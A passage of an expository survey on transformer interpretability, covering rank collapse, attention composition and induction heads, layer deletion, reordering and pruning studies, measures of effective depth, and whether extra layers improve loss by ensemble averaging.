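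Later work has revised the explanation of how transformers avoid rank collapse. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that normalization can prevent complete collapse with suitable value matrices, although Dong and colleagues had thought it plays no role. It also shows that limiting attention to nearby tokens slows the collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) argues that residual connections are enough to avoid rank collapse without MLPs, because adding a head's output to the residual stream almost always raises a rank that is below its maximum. But rank counts any difference between positions, however tiny, so this result doesn't guarantee that the differences stay large enough to be useful.

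*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) compares models by applying the expansion by order to attention rollout, which multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers to estimate roughly how information spreads between positions. The first-order part of the expansion is the average of all the layers' patterns. The method describes where information could flow but leaves out the OV matrices, which determine what each head moves.

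### Attention scores have their own paths

The term-importance analysis holds every attention pattern fixed, so it can't show how the model arrived at those patterns. In the first layer, the scores depend only on the token embeddings (and, in these models, on position). A second-layer head reads the embedding plus 12 first-layer writes, and it does so twice, once for the query and once for the key:

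score(i, j) = (x₀ + a₁ + … + a₁₂)ᵢᵀ W_QK (x₀ + a₁ + … + a₁₂)ⱼ

Here x₀ is the embedding, and a₁ to a₁₂ are the vectors the first layer adds to it. The product expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms for each second-layer head, or 2,028 for all twelve heads. The expansion of the logits contains none of these terms.

Composition is one component's use of what an earlier component wrote, and two attention heads can compose in three ways:

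- In Q-composition, the earlier write is part of the later head's query and changes what the current position looks for.
- In K-composition, the earlier write is part of the key and changes which queries a position matches.
- In V-composition, the earlier write is part of the value, so the later head moves it on. This creates a virtual head.

Only V-composition creates higher-order terms in the logits. Q- and K-composition change the attention patterns, and we can't reduce them to additional heads with fixed patterns. Given the first-layer patterns, the scores split exactly into a sum of terms, but the terms' effects on attention are not additive. Suppose 101 positions all have a score of 0. Adding one term that raises a position's score by 3 gives that position 17% of the attention, while adding two such terms gives it 80%.

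The order of a term is the number of heads that carried the information to the output, excluding the heads that determined where those heads attended. A model can therefore have only first-order terms in its logits and still depend on several steps in sequence.

### How an induction head works

The best-known example of such a dependence is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. After "A B … A", it predicts "B", whatever A and B are. In small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that composition seemed to serve mainly this purpose. The simplest version needs two heads:

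1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of the first "B" attends one token back, to "A", and adds information about "A" to the stream. The stream at this position now contains "B", from the embedding, and a trace of "A", from the head.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the last "A" forms its query from that token. Its key matrix reads the part of the stream where the previous-token head writes. The key at the first "B" therefore matches the query, and the induction head attends to that position.
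3. The induction head's value comes from the embedding of "B", and its OV circuit copies the token, so the logit of "B" rises.

In the expansion of the logits, this is a first-order term, since information about "B" travels from its embedding through one head to the output. The previous-token head isn't on that path, but without it, the key at the first "B" would contain only "B", and the induction head could not attend to the right position. The two layers combine in the attention scores, in the term that pairs a query taken directly from the embedding with a key that came through the previous-token head. As *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out, this is only one of many terms, so the head's weights have to suppress the others for the mechanism to work cleanly.

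Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language is no help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies another small model, which had reached 99.99% accuracy on a task that needs induction, and separates the first layer's direct contribution to the output from its effect through the second layer. Removing the first layer's writes from the final sum, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The first-layer heads therefore contributed to accuracy almost entirely through the second layer.

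The evidence from larger models is consistent with this but less clear-cut. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measured how often three language models ranked the right token first on random repeated sequences, before and after removing 8 or 9 previous-token heads:

| Model | All heads present | Previous-token heads removed | Matched random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
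| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

In Pythia, the loss is clearly specific to the previous-token heads. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same loss. All three models also did poorly on this version of the task before any heads were removed, so there was little room to measure a drop.

### Can one layer do the same?

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can perform induction only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the text. They measure size as the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits of precision per number. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the text's length.

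The proof uses a text of k pairs followed by a question mark. The second symbol in each pair is a random bit. The first is a 0, except in one pair, where it is also a question mark, and the model has to output the bit that follows this earlier question mark. In a single layer, a bit's key and value depend only on the bit and its position, because no earlier head has recorded which symbol came before it. The bits' total contribution to the final position is therefore the same wherever the earlier question mark is. Any bit could be the answer, so this total has to contain all k of them, but a head can pass on only a limited number of bits. An MLP at the end of the layer would not help, because the proof allows any function after the attention step.

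Experiments in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) agree with the proof. One-layer models failed on a simplified version of the task. In a successful model, previous-token heads appeared in the first layer and induction heads in the second at the same point in training, just as the loss dropped. This task requires two dependent steps in any model of reasonable size, even though the result counts as first-order in the path expansion of the logits.

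### More composition than it first seemed

Elhage and colleagues originally reported that the only significant composition in their two-layer model was K-composition between a single first-layer head, which was the previous-token head, and some second-layer heads. They measured composition from the weights by dividing the size of a product such as W_QK W_OV by the sizes of its two factors. A large ratio means that the later head reads from the part of the residual stream that the earlier head writes to.

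Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later reported a bug in the library that computed these sizes. To save time, the code changed the order in which it multiplied the matrices. This doesn't matter for eigenvalues, but it can change the size of a product, because two matrices can give zero in one order and not in the other. The code had instead measured how much of an induction head's query comes from the part of the stream that the previous-token head moves information into. Induction heads score very highly on this measure, so other kinds of composition hardly showed up.

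The bug affected only one diagram. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is just as strong, but two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so they can match on more than the preceding token. The result about virtual heads came from running the model, not from this diagram, so it still holds for the model studied.

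*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, heads that attend one token back appear to form chains that bring more distant context to the induction heads. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), the two-layer induction circuit performs exact matching only in the limit of very sharp attention. With softer attention, it blends the tokens that followed several partial matches, much as classical language models smooth word counts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the induction mechanism in larger models with MLPs as more complex than the two-head version.

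The type of composition also depends on the model. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so the token at the current position is hidden and can't supply the query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that such a model builds both the query and the key from neighbouring tokens, which requires Q-composition as well as K-composition.

V-composition can be essential as well. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to name whichever of two people a short sequence mentions only once. Removing the first head's output from the input to the second head's query matrix cut accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the value matrix and 27% for the key matrix. So the small effect of virtual heads in the 2021 model doesn't hold for all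 two-layer transformers. But a one-layer model with two heads also solved Adhikari's task perfectly, without any composition, which shows that training can produce a chain of dependent steps even where the task doesn't require one.

### MLPs, normalization and the number of terms

The expansion is exact for attention-only models, but standard transformers also have MLPs, which contain about two-thirds of their weights. A neuron's input is a linear function of the residual stream, so we can split it into contributions from tokens and heads. The effect of the last MLP's neurons on the logits is also linear, apart from normalization. But the activation function between a neuron's input and output is nonlinear even when the attention patterns are fixed, so paths have to end at each MLP and start again from its output. Many heads also take MLP outputs as input, so Elhage and colleagues estimate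 that attention paths alone would explain less than a third of a standard model's weights.

Normalization is a smaller problem. It divides the vector at each position by a single number that depends on the text (we can fold its other steps into the neighbouring weights). We can record that number and hold it fixed, like an attention pattern, and it then rescales every path through that layer. But paths through different layers have different scaling factors, so their sizes are hard to compare. For example, if two virtual heads combine heads from different layers, we can't tell from the weights alone which is more important.

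Even where the expansion is exact, it can have too many terms to examine one by one. Removing terms by order avoids listing them, since it needs only one additional run per order. But this gives only a total for all terms of that order, so finding the important ones among thousands or billions takes other methods. The attention scores add to the problem because each layer's attention patterns have their own expansion, which involves all the earlier layers.

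### When a path term pushes towards the wrong token

Even in a one-layer model, a large term can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study from Anthropic, expanded a model with four heads, an MLP and no normalization. To include the MLP in the expansion, the researchers replaced it with a transcoder, a separately trained approximation whose units are easier to interpret. They then computed the virtual weights between tokens, positions, these units and the logits, which expanded the model's 2.9 million weights into about 331 million.

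For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path, however, the largest weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

The researchers call this an interference weight and attribute it to a lack of space in the stream. The direct path is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million, but the model builds it from two matrices with only 2.1 million numbers in total, because every token has to pass through a stream of 256 dimensions. Training therefore can't set each entry separately. Some entries end up large as a side effect of making others right, which does little harm as long as other paths compensate.

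They do compensate in this example. The direct path as a whole, including position, scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total. Elhage and colleagues had described one-layer attention-only models as an ensemble of a word-pair model and several skip-trigram models. That is a fair description of how the terms combine, but each term may not make a sensible prediction by itself.

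To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while a weight's size predicted helpfulness poorly. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3.

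Most of the expansion can therefore be removed, but what remains is still large. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.43% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has.

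## What happens when layers of a language model are skipped, removed or reordered?

Researchers can test a whole layer of a large transformer with one additional run, instead of testing the model's many paths one by one. They delete the layer as Veit and colleagues deleted blocks of image networks, except that each deletion bypasses two blocks, the layer's attention part and its MLP. The tests need access to a model's weights, so they cover openly released models, mostly from 2019 to 2025.

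### Deleting or swapping one layer

The 2016 deletion test reached language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Only the very first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer caused a barely perceptible increase in perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token. (A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.)

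*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also swapped neighbouring layers, in models including the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changing the middle layers did the least harm, and changing the first and last layers did the most. Removing or moving the final layer broke the model, which doesn't fit the 2023 result.

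One reason the last layer can be special is that its MLP may effectively belong with the unembedding, as Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *ShortGPT*. They tested Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023, and measured a perplexity of 7.60 for the full model and 13.37 without its last layer. Removing only that layer's attention gave 7.65, while removing only its MLP gave 12.35.

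"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?", the 2024 paper that reported the layer swaps, proposes that a language model works in four stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and phrases, and the next ones refine features of the text. In the third stage, which the paper calls prediction ensembling and which starts at about the midpoint, many neurons raise the scores of plausible next tokens. In the last few layers, other neurons mostly lower scores. The paper tests the ensembling stage with simple classifiers trained to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used just one. This is weak evidence for ensembling inside the model, because a trained classifier usually improves with more informative inputs, regardless of how the model combines them.

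### Changing the order of the middle layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried more drastic changes. They left the first and last few layers of Llama 2 7B in place and altered how the middle ones ran, again without retraining. The table ranks the changes by their effect on the median score over five benchmarks.

| Change to the middle layers | Rank, from least to most harmful |
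|---|---|
| All read the same state, outputs averaged, step run three times | 1 |
| Random order | 2 |
| Reverse order | 3 |
| All read the same state, outputs averaged, step run once | 4 |
| All skipped | 5 |
| All replaced by copies of the centre layer | 6 |

Running the middle layers in reverse order did less harm than skipping them, so a middle layer can still add something useful when it receives a state from the wrong point in the layer order. But the layers do not all do the same job, because replacing them with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced scores to chance. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated layer pushed the residual stream away from the states that later layers normally receive.

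Letting all the layers read the same state resembles the test for telling independent ensemble members from refining blocks, which should overshoot. However, Sun and colleagues averaged the layers' outputs instead of adding up their writes. If each of M layers returns h + fᵢ(h), the average is

h + (1/M) Σᵢ fᵢ(h)

so the layers together add only 1/M of the usual sum. Running the step about M times would bring the total back to roughly its normal size. This may explain why the best number of repetitions grew in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues offer a different explanation, that some layers contribute only once others have added what they need. The experiment can't separate the two, so it is not a clean test of independence.

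Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and ARC, a set of science questions, fell fastest under most of the changes to the layers. Scores on common-sense questions fell less. In one GSM8K problem, a model with a few middle layers run in parallel set up the right multiplications but calculated 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 and 3 × $42 as $142. Reordering hurt Pythia 6.9B more than Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B.

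### Pruning up to half of the layers

Pruning means permanently removing parts of a trained model, usually so that it takes fewer resources to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed a run of consecutive layers. They chose layers for which the residual stream pointed in nearly the same direction before and after the run. They then retrained the model briefly to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap.

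As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, stayed nearly flat up to a threshold and then dropped to the 25% expected from guessing. The threshold was 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could lose roughly 40 of its 80 layers before its accuracy dropped.

The same model's accuracy on GSM8K started falling as soon as any layers were removed, as did its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge. The pruned model's MMLU score stayed fairly flat even when it had to write out its reasoning before answering, so generating a long answer was not enough to cause such a drop. The drop on HellaSwag fits the reasoning explanation less well, because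 Sun and colleagues count HellaSwag among the tasks that need little step-by-step reasoning.

Men and colleagues pruned without retraining. They scored each layer by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer, and removed the layers with the lowest scores. Removing about 27% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B had very uneven effects:

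| Benchmark | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.39 | 43.96 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 71.62 | 74.71 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 71.26 | 53.02 |
| XSum (writing summaries) | 19.40 | 0.67 |

The pruned model could no longer write a summary, a loss that its MMLU and BoolQ scores did not show. The larger Llama 2 13B kept more of this ability. With 10 of its 40 layers removed, its summary score fell from 23.45 to 17.59. Its MMLU score fell from 55.00 to 54.69 in the paper's main results, though the introduction gives the score after pruning as 52.2.

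A multiple-choice score can miss damage to a model because it depends only on which option the model ranks highest. As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily, even where MMLU accuracy stayed flat. After they retrained the pruned models, the loss still rose slowly as more layers were removed, without jumping at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

### Unnecessary, similar or independent?

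These findings involve three separate claims, although researchers often infer one from another. A layer is unnecessary for a task if the model does the task equally well without it. A layer is similar to its neighbours if the residual stream hardly changes from one layer to the next. Layers work independently if each writes the same output to the stream whether or not the others run.

A layer can be necessary even if the states before and after it are similar. Suppose the stream is (100, 0) and a layer adds (0, 5). The cosine similarity between the old and new states is about 0.999, which gives a Block Influence of about 0.001, so this layer would be among the first removed. Removing it would be harmless if the output depended only on the first number, but would erase the entire answer if the output depended only on the second. Men and colleagues found that removing layers with low scores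 usually causes less damage, but this correlation across layers doesn't guarantee that any particular layer is safe to remove. Layers with similar states can also compute different functions, as the failure of the copied centre layer shows.

A layer can also be unnecessary without being independent of other layers. For example, the second of two layers might write the answer only if the first has not already done so. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but what the second layer writes depends completely on the first. Conversely, two layers can be independent and both necessary if neither uses the other's output and each supplies a different half of the answer.

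Gromov and colleagues reason that losing a few layers might not matter much if what each layer writes were independent of the others, but that deleting one layer changes the input to all the later ones. They therefore based their method on similarity, expecting a deletion to do little harm where the state changes slowly from layer to layer. Testing independence requires looking at what the remaining layers write after a deletion.

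### What skipping a layer does to later layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) made that comparison in several Llama and Qwen models. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and made most of their measurements on ten GSM8K problems.

They first divided the length of each layer's write by the length of the stream it entered. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The stream grows as layers add to it, which explains a gradual decline but not a sudden drop. If all writes had the same length and unrelated directions, their relative size would fall with depth ℓ as 1/√ℓ, as in image networks before training. It would be 22% after 20 layers, 16% after 40 and 13% after 60.

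The direction of the writes changed at about the same place. In much of the first half, they tended to point against the existing stream, which would erase some of its content, while in the second half they tended to point along it, which would strengthen its existing content. Csordás and colleagues treat this as only a rough indication, because one write can erase some features while adding others.

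They then skipped one layer s at a time and measured how much the write of each later layer l changed:

‖wₗ − w̄ₗ‖ / ‖wₗ‖

Here wₗ is the normal write and w̄ₗ is the write after the deletion. If a layer normally writes (3, 4) and now writes (3, 3), the change is 1/5, or 20%. The result for each pair of layers is the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that a dependence that appears only occasionally still shows up.

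Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the model's output probabilities about as much. This suggests that the second-half layers are fairly independent of each other but still necessary, a combination that a pruning score can't reveal. Their independence may be partly due to how little each adds relative to the size of the residual stream. Removing a small addition barely alters the normalized input to the next layer, so that layer's output will tend to stay much the same.

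Another version of the test skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. The architecture explains part of this, because a layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in a later layer. The last layer's output therefore cannot reach them at all. But a layer just past the middle of an 80-layer model has nearly 40 layers of attention after it, so its small effect must come from what the model learned.

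Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly adjusts the prediction for the current token. To check this, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer to get an intermediate prediction. These predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the effect on later tokens disappeared.

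The division into halves was weaker in the Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 32B behaved differently. Its early layers seemed to gather information without building on each other's results from earlier tokens. Around layer 40, the model began to combine this information across tokens, largely through a single layer. Its later layers made larger relative contributions than its early ones.

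Even in Llama, the layers were not fully independent. When the researchers subtracted what one layer had added from the input of one later layer at a time, a few pairs of layers showed strong direct effects, sometimes even when the layers were far apart. We would expect mechanisms like the induction head to produce such pairs.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

A transformer can pass an intermediate result only to later layers. If a question needs several dependent steps within a single token's computation, the later steps should therefore happen in later layers. For example, to answer "Who is married to the author of this book?", a model might first find the author and then the spouse.

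To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect eₗ on later tokens:

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

If layers 10, 20 and 30 had effects of 2, 1 and 1, and all other layers had none, the score would be 17.5. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the number of steps in questions from MQuAKE, a set of chained factual questions, or with the difficulty of problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. This held for both the Llama and the Qwen models.

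They also replaced the residual stream at one token with an average, uninformative state, starting at different layers, to find out up to which layer that token still mattered. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and hardly at all after that. If the model had computed the steps in order across its layers, the numbers for the last step should have mattered until a later layer than the others. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear.

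These tests are good evidence against the simple picture that each additional step moves the computation to deeper layers, but weaker evidence that the models do no multi-step computation at all. An average over layers can stay the same even if a few important layers change, and a problem's difficulty level is only a rough guide to how many dependent steps it needs. A model that writes out its solution can also spread the steps over many tokens, so no single token needs a long chain of layers. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how the models solve the problems.

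The training method seems to matter. When the same researchers trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, especially when the models were not also trained to predict the questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had much less effect, mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. Transformers therefore do not have to use a fixed depth of processing.

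Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, that easier predictions use fewer layers. They studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early guesses. Punctuation marks and words like "the" reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. When a factual answer had several tokens, the first token took the most layers to appear.

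For multiple-choice questions, the models first moved the valid options to the top ranks, usually within the first half of the layers, and chose between them later. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this without the lens by copying the state from a sentiment question, answered with "positive" or "negative", into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied the state at an early layer, but switched to "positive" or "negative" when they copied it after the layers where the valid options reach the top ranks.

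The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Gupta and colleagues measured when the eventual answer becomes readable from the residual stream, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later computation. An answer can become readable early even though every layer runs and many of them still adjust its probability. Chance may also explain part of the pattern for common words. If the early layers predict "the" in almost any context, they will sometimes be right.

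### Is a deeper model a stretched version of a shallow one?

Csordás and colleagues also compared two independently trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's. If the larger model used its additional layers for new kinds of computation, some of its states should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one.

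Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at about the same relative depth in the large one. For example, a layer halfway through the small model best predicted a layer about halfway through the large model. The researchers concluded that the larger model probably carries out the same kind of computation in smaller steps.

A good match at equal relative depth is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out new computation in the deeper model. Both models start from token embeddings and end with predictions for the same text, so their first and last layers should correspond anyway. A linear map can also capture the large features that two states share while missing a small one that only the deeper model computes. The comparison covers only one pair of models because training all the maps took 80 GPU-days.

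Smaller steps can still be worthwhile. In a comparison of 132 openly released base models by the same researchers, deeper models scored higher on benchmarks, even after allowing for width. According to *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, transformers make fuller use of their depth when layers are gradually inserted in the middle during training than when all the layers are there from the start. The weak second half seen in Llama 3.1 is therefore at least partly a result of how the model was trained.

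### Three meanings of "effective depth"

Many of these results appear in the literature under the heading of effective depth, a term with at least three meanings:

| What researchers count | How they measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Gradient through paths of each length | About 11 of 54 blocks in the 2016 image network |
| Distinguishable states of the stream | Similarity between the states after different layers | About 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers |
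| Layers that matter for the output | Performance after removing layers | Roughly half of the 80 layers of Llama 2 70B on MMLU, but many more on GSM8K |

The second meaning is the easiest to misread. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) took 16 language models and, within each, scored how similar the stream was after every pair of layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its formula amounts to 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs, including each layer paired with itself. The result would be 1 if all the states were the same, and L, the number of layers, if they were completely unrelated.

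In practice it can't get near L, because the stream is a running sum. Suppose every layer writes something entirely new, with no overlap between the writes. The states after layers 20 and 30 still share the first 20 writes, which gives them a similarity of 20/30. Averaged over all pairs, such ratios come to (L + 1)/(2L), just over one half, so the effective depth is

2L / (L + 1)

This is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 however many layers there are. A value of 1.5 in a 32-layer model therefore does not mean that 30 layers are idle, and Gahtan and colleagues warn against that reading. They also found similar values in models with random weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effective depth was about 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random weights.

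Fifteen of the 16 models fell 20–44% below the reference value. Correlations between the writes of different layers largely explained the gap, while differences in the size of the writes did not. This supports the view that layers often change the residual stream in related directions, as iterative refinement would predict. It does not show whether any of the layers are unnecessary.

Dividing effective depth by the number of layers, L, can also mislead, because the reference value becomes 2/(L + 1), which falls as models get deeper. Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with lower ratios tended to have higher MMLU scores, but the higher-scoring models also tended to be larger and deeper. The ratio does not measure the fraction of layers in use. It is typically about 0.03 to 0.05 for models with at least 7 billion parameters, which would imply that about 95% of layers could be deleted, but the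 pruning studies could delete only a quarter to a half, and only on some tasks.

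## Do extra layers improve language models by averaging?

Deeper language models tend to perform better than shallower ones, even though many of their layers make small, apparently similar changes to the residual stream. Extra layers may help because they act like repeated measurements of the same quantity. Each measurement is inaccurate, but the errors partly cancel, so more layers give a better prediction without computing anything new. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* by examining how the loss falls as depth increases.

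### Three accounts of added depth

Liu and colleagues compare three accounts of how extra layers improve language models. One of these, compositional assembly, is the pipeline view applied to language models, in which successive layers might handle grammar, then meaning, then reasoning. A deeper model would have much the same early layers as a shallower one, followed by new layers for structure that the shallower model can't capture. Simple inputs should need fewer layers, so the residual stream should stop changing earlier for some tokens than for others.

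In procedural assembly, the stream follows a smooth curve from input to output, and each layer takes one short step along it. More layers make the steps shorter, so the network follows the curve more closely, as a polygon with more sides comes closer to a circle.

In ensemble averaging, each layer roughly estimates the entire change needed in the residual stream and adds a small fraction of that estimate. The members of this ensemble are the layers, perhaps a few dozen, rather than the exponentially many paths of the 2016 account. Unlike a refining layer, an averaging layer would add the same thing regardless of what the other layers had done.

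### Why averaging gives 1/ℓ and a smooth process 1/ℓ³

Let ℓ be the number of layers and T the total change that would turn the input into the right final state. If layer i estimates T with an error eᵢ and adds 1/ℓ of its estimate, the layers together add

(1/ℓ) Σ (T + eᵢ) = T + (1/ℓ) Σ eᵢ

Suppose the errors have an average squared length of σ² and are unrelated to each other. The sum of ℓ errors then has an average squared length of ℓσ². Dividing the sum by ℓ divides its squared length by ℓ², so the final state has an average squared error of σ²/ℓ. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the central limit theorem, although it only requires that the variances of unrelated errors add.

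The loss is lowest at the right final state, so its slope there is zero, and a small error raises the loss in proportion to its square. The loss caused by limited depth therefore falls as 1/ℓ, so doubling the number of layers halves it. If all layers made the same error, averaging would not reduce the loss.

If ℓ layers approximate a smooth process, each layer covers 1/ℓ of the curve in a straight step. The curve's direction changes by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ during the step, so the step misses its endpoint by about 1/ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/ℓ². If the ℓ errors are unrelated, the total error is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^(3/2), and squaring it gives a loss that falls as 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth would cut this part of the loss to an eighth.

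However, the errors of a smooth process can be related. For example, straight steps along the tangents of a circle always end outside it. Errors that all point the same way add up to about ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ, so the loss falls only as 1/ℓ². In a third case, the layers have not yet learned the right steps, and each contributes an error of about 1/ℓ, as in averaging.

| How the layers work | Error per layer | Loss if errors are unrelated | Loss if errors all align |
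|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ | Does not fall |
| Smooth process, well trained | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ³ | 1/ℓ² |
| Smooth process, poorly trained | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ | Does not fall |

Compositional assembly has no row in the table because it doesn't predict a particular exponent. Liu and colleagues expect its effect on the loss to depend heavily on the structure of the data. A measured exponent can therefore be evidence against a well-trained smooth process, but not against compositional assembly.

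### How far each layer turns the stream

The case for averaging comes mainly from measurements of the residual stream. Liu and colleagues ran the 24-layer Pythia-410M on about two million tokens of web text and measured the angle between the stream before and after each layer. They compared each token's angles with two idealized patterns. In one, every middle layer turns the stream by about 26°, and in the other, the turning stops after the first few layers. The tokens fell into two clusters, with 99.6% in the one that matched the even pattern. The other 0.4% were close to the early-stopping pattern, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents.

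The first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90° in Pythia models of every depth, so they may have fixed functions. The middle layers turned it by an angle roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. Liu and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in Qwen2.5 and OPT models, although the two clusters were less distinct in OPT. They concluded that most layers do not work compositionally for most tokens.

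This is good evidence against a model in which easy tokens finish early and deeper models add new stages at the end. It is weaker evidence against composition in general, because layers that turn the stream equally far can still compute different functions. The same researchers acknowledge that their measurements describe the layers statistically and can't show what any one layer does.

To distinguish a smooth process from averaging, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Two short steps along a smooth curve should point in nearly the same direction, but the angles in the language models were large, so the vectors from neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated. The researchers did not consider this conclusive by itself, because they had no angles from a network known to follow a smooth process for comparison.

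If layers are averaging, neighbouring writes should also agree somewhat, because every write contains the same T/ℓ. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, only a tenth of each write's squared length is shared, and the rest is error. Over 24 layers, the shared parts add up in one direction while the errors partly cancel, so the shared total has about 2.7 times the squared length of the accumulated error. Weak correlation is therefore compatible with averaging, but only if each layer's estimate is very poor.

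### Fitting the loss of the Chinchilla models

The estimate of the exponent itself comes from models that DeepMind trained for its 2022 Chinchilla study of model size and training data. Liu and colleagues used losses that other researchers had reconstructed from the published study, and fitted the formula

loss = c_m/mᵃ + c_ℓ/ℓᵇ + c_D/Dᵈ + L₀

where m is the width of the residual stream, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. They left out the 40 points with the highest losses, most of which came from early in training, and kept 203. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula matched the losses to within 0.4% on average.

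An exponent of 3 is six standard errors from the fitted value, and an exponent of 2 is almost three. When Liu and colleagues replaced ℓ with ℓ − 2, because the first and last layers seemed to behave differently from the rest, the depth exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2. They also repeated the original fit on 200 random resamples of the data, which gave an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a well-determined fit, this standard deviation should be similar to the standard error, but it is about a fifteenth as large, so the wider range given by the standard error is safer to use.

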